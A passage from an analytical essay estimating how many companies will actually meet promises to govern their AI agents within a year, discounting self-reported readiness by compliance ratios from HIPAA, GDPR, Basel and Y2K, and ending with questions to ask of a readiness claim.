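If the ratio is 0.58, a single company's promise has at most a 58% chance of coming true, unless we know something that sets that company apart.

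The lowest self-reported figure, 18%, is probably too low. In Deloitte's survey, 21% of companies already said they had a mature model for governing agents, so 18% would mean the share had fallen. That could happen if companies judged themselves more strictly, as some banks did, but it would be odd to expect it.

A second calculation avoids this problem by discounting only the growth. If 21% of companies are ready now and 60% expect to be, the forecast gain is 39 percentage points. HIPAA providers achieved about 45% of the gain they had forecast, and payers achieved 88%. At those rates, 39% or 55% of companies would be ready, assuming those ready now stay ready.

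In BCG's survey on responsible AI, companies' detailed answers supported only 46% of their claims of full implementation. If 35% of companies called themselves ready and 46% of those claims held up, about 16% would really be ready. This agrees with the figure from the HIPAA audits, though partly by luck.

A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that 35–40% of companies would later say they were ready, about 15% could support the claim with detailed answers, and fewer than 5% would satisfy an assessor who accepted no gaps.

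### Why the range is so wide

Much of the spread comes from differences in how surveyors and assessors measure success. In the same week that Capgemini reported 28% compliance with the GDPR, the IAPP reported 9%. If Capgemini had also found 9%, its ratio would have been 0.10 instead of 0.30, and the estimate for agents would be 6% instead of 18%.

The ratio also depends on when compliance is measured. *Survey*, an article in Health Imaging, reported a compliance rate for the summer of 2006 that raises the HIPAA providers' ratio from 0.58 to 0.76. A company that promises to govern its agents within one year may well take two years to do it.

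Forecasts were most accurate when the requirement was precise, organizations could test themselves, failure had quick consequences, and success didn't depend on many other people or projects. The year 2000 repairs met most of these conditions, while the banks met almost none.

Parts of agent governance could have the same advantages. For example, "A named employee can stop any registered agent within five minutes" is a precise requirement that a company can test today, unlike "We will have appropriate oversight." A company that builds its own agents can usually add logs and a stop button itself, but one whose agents run inside a supplier's software may have to wait for the supplier.

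A severe penalty does little to make forecasts more accurate if it is unlikely to be imposed. The GDPR allows very large fines, yet large companies' forecasts were among the least accurate. The HIPAA surveys found something similar. AuntMinnie reported that, after the June 2005 round, Phoenix and HIMSS concluded that many organizations had "simply chosen not to implement" many of the requirements.

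These four conditions help place a new case within the range, but they come from a handful of cases whose results were already known, which makes it easy to find a pattern. They also leave a lot unexplained. Payers and providers faced the same HIPAA security rule, weak enforcement and lack of a test, but their ratios were 0.93 and 0.58.

### How much the estimate can bear

The 18–56% range comes from the ratios in three cases. If agent governance were a random draw from the same population as those cases, its ratio would have a 50% chance of falling outside their range. With 20 cases, the chance would be less than 10%.

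Data on IT projects offer a rough check on the starting point of 35–40%. About eight in ten of the 36 British projects finished late. If companies' agent governance plans did no better, only about 12% of all companies would be ready on time. Worldwide, about half of the IT projects finished late, and at that rate about 30% of companies would be ready on time. Both figures are lower than the starting point, but they include only projects that finished by the planned date, and a survey a few months later would include more.

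Failures are also more likely to become known. The Basel Committee might have stopped publishing progress reports if the banks had met their first deadline, and a press release about companies that kept their promises would attract little attention. Forecasts look much more accurate in surveys that check them regularly, whatever the result. The ratios for US businesses' forecasts of their AI use have stayed around one, although using AI is easier than governing it. The true ratio for an ordinary deadline is therefore probably higher than the famous cases suggest.

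All-or-nothing standards also make the ratios look worse. Including companies that were close to complying with the GDPR raises the ratio from 0.30 to 0.63, which would give 38% in the example. The banks still do badly when partial progress counts, because their average rating rose by only about 4% of what their last set of dates implied.

Agent governance differs from all these cases because it has no single deadline and no agreed standard. Without a standard, a company can reach its goal by lowering it, which would raise the self-reported ratio without improving governance. The lack of a deadline probably lowers the ratio. Students met most of their due dates but missed most of the dates they predicted, and "within a year" is more like a student's own prediction. Nobody outside the company is waiting for the result, so there may be no final rush like the one before HIPAA's privacy deadline.

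The number of agents to govern also grows while companies are adding controls. Technology executives in IBM's survey reported an average of about 1,200 agents per company and expected 38% more by 2027. A company with 1,200 agents that can bring 100 a month under control might plan to finish in 12 months. If 38 new agents arrive each month without controls, it will need more than 19 months. If every new agent has controls from its first day, it can still finish in 12.

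Some of what agents will do has no precedent. Critics of reference class forecasting point out that past data can measure known risks but not new kinds of surprises. For example, an inventory that is complete today could become useless if agents start creating other agents, and the HIPAA and banking figures don't reflect that risk.

AI could also make the work faster than it was in any of the earlier cases. Better software tools helped with the year 2000 repairs, and AI agents can now write logging code, search for undocumented systems and draft records for auditors. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic found that AI was responsible for most of a large increase in the pace of the company's model development, so big gains are possible in at least some technical work.

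There is little sign of this in governance so far. In an assessment published in 2023, the Basel Committee found that AI had not materially affected how banks handle risk data. Such use was still at an early stage in January 2026. McKinsey's average score for AI governance has risen only slowly. Models have improved so quickly that these results may be a poor guide to 2027.

The speed-up would have to be large, though, because the median British IT project would need to take 34% less time to finish on schedule. If AI halved the time for every task it helped with, those tasks would have to make up about two-thirds of the project's time. Writing code and documents could account for that much in some companies, but in others most of the time goes on deciding who is responsible, negotiating with suppliers and getting budgets approved. Companies may already have allowed for AI's help in their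 forecasts, in which case it doesn't justify a smaller discount.

### Questions to ask of a readiness claim

- What will the company be able to do, and by what date? If it can't answer both parts, nobody will be able to tell whether it was right.
- Who will judge the result? The estimate for a company that grades itself can be several times higher than for one that faces a strict assessor.
- How much of the work is finished today? The share of agents that already have an owner, limited permissions and logs is better evidence than a project plan.
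- What happened to the company's last few forecasts of this kind? A good record justifies a smaller discount, while a company that has already missed this date once deserves a larger one.
- Has anyone tried it? The company could stop an agent during working hours, or pick one at random and reconstruct what it did last month.
- What has to arrive from someone else, such as a software supplier, before the company can finish?
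- What will it cost the company to be late, and how soon?
- Do new agents get the same controls from the start? If not, the company may be falling behind even while it completes its plan.
- How likely does the company think it is to succeed, as a percentage, and would its security chief give the same number?
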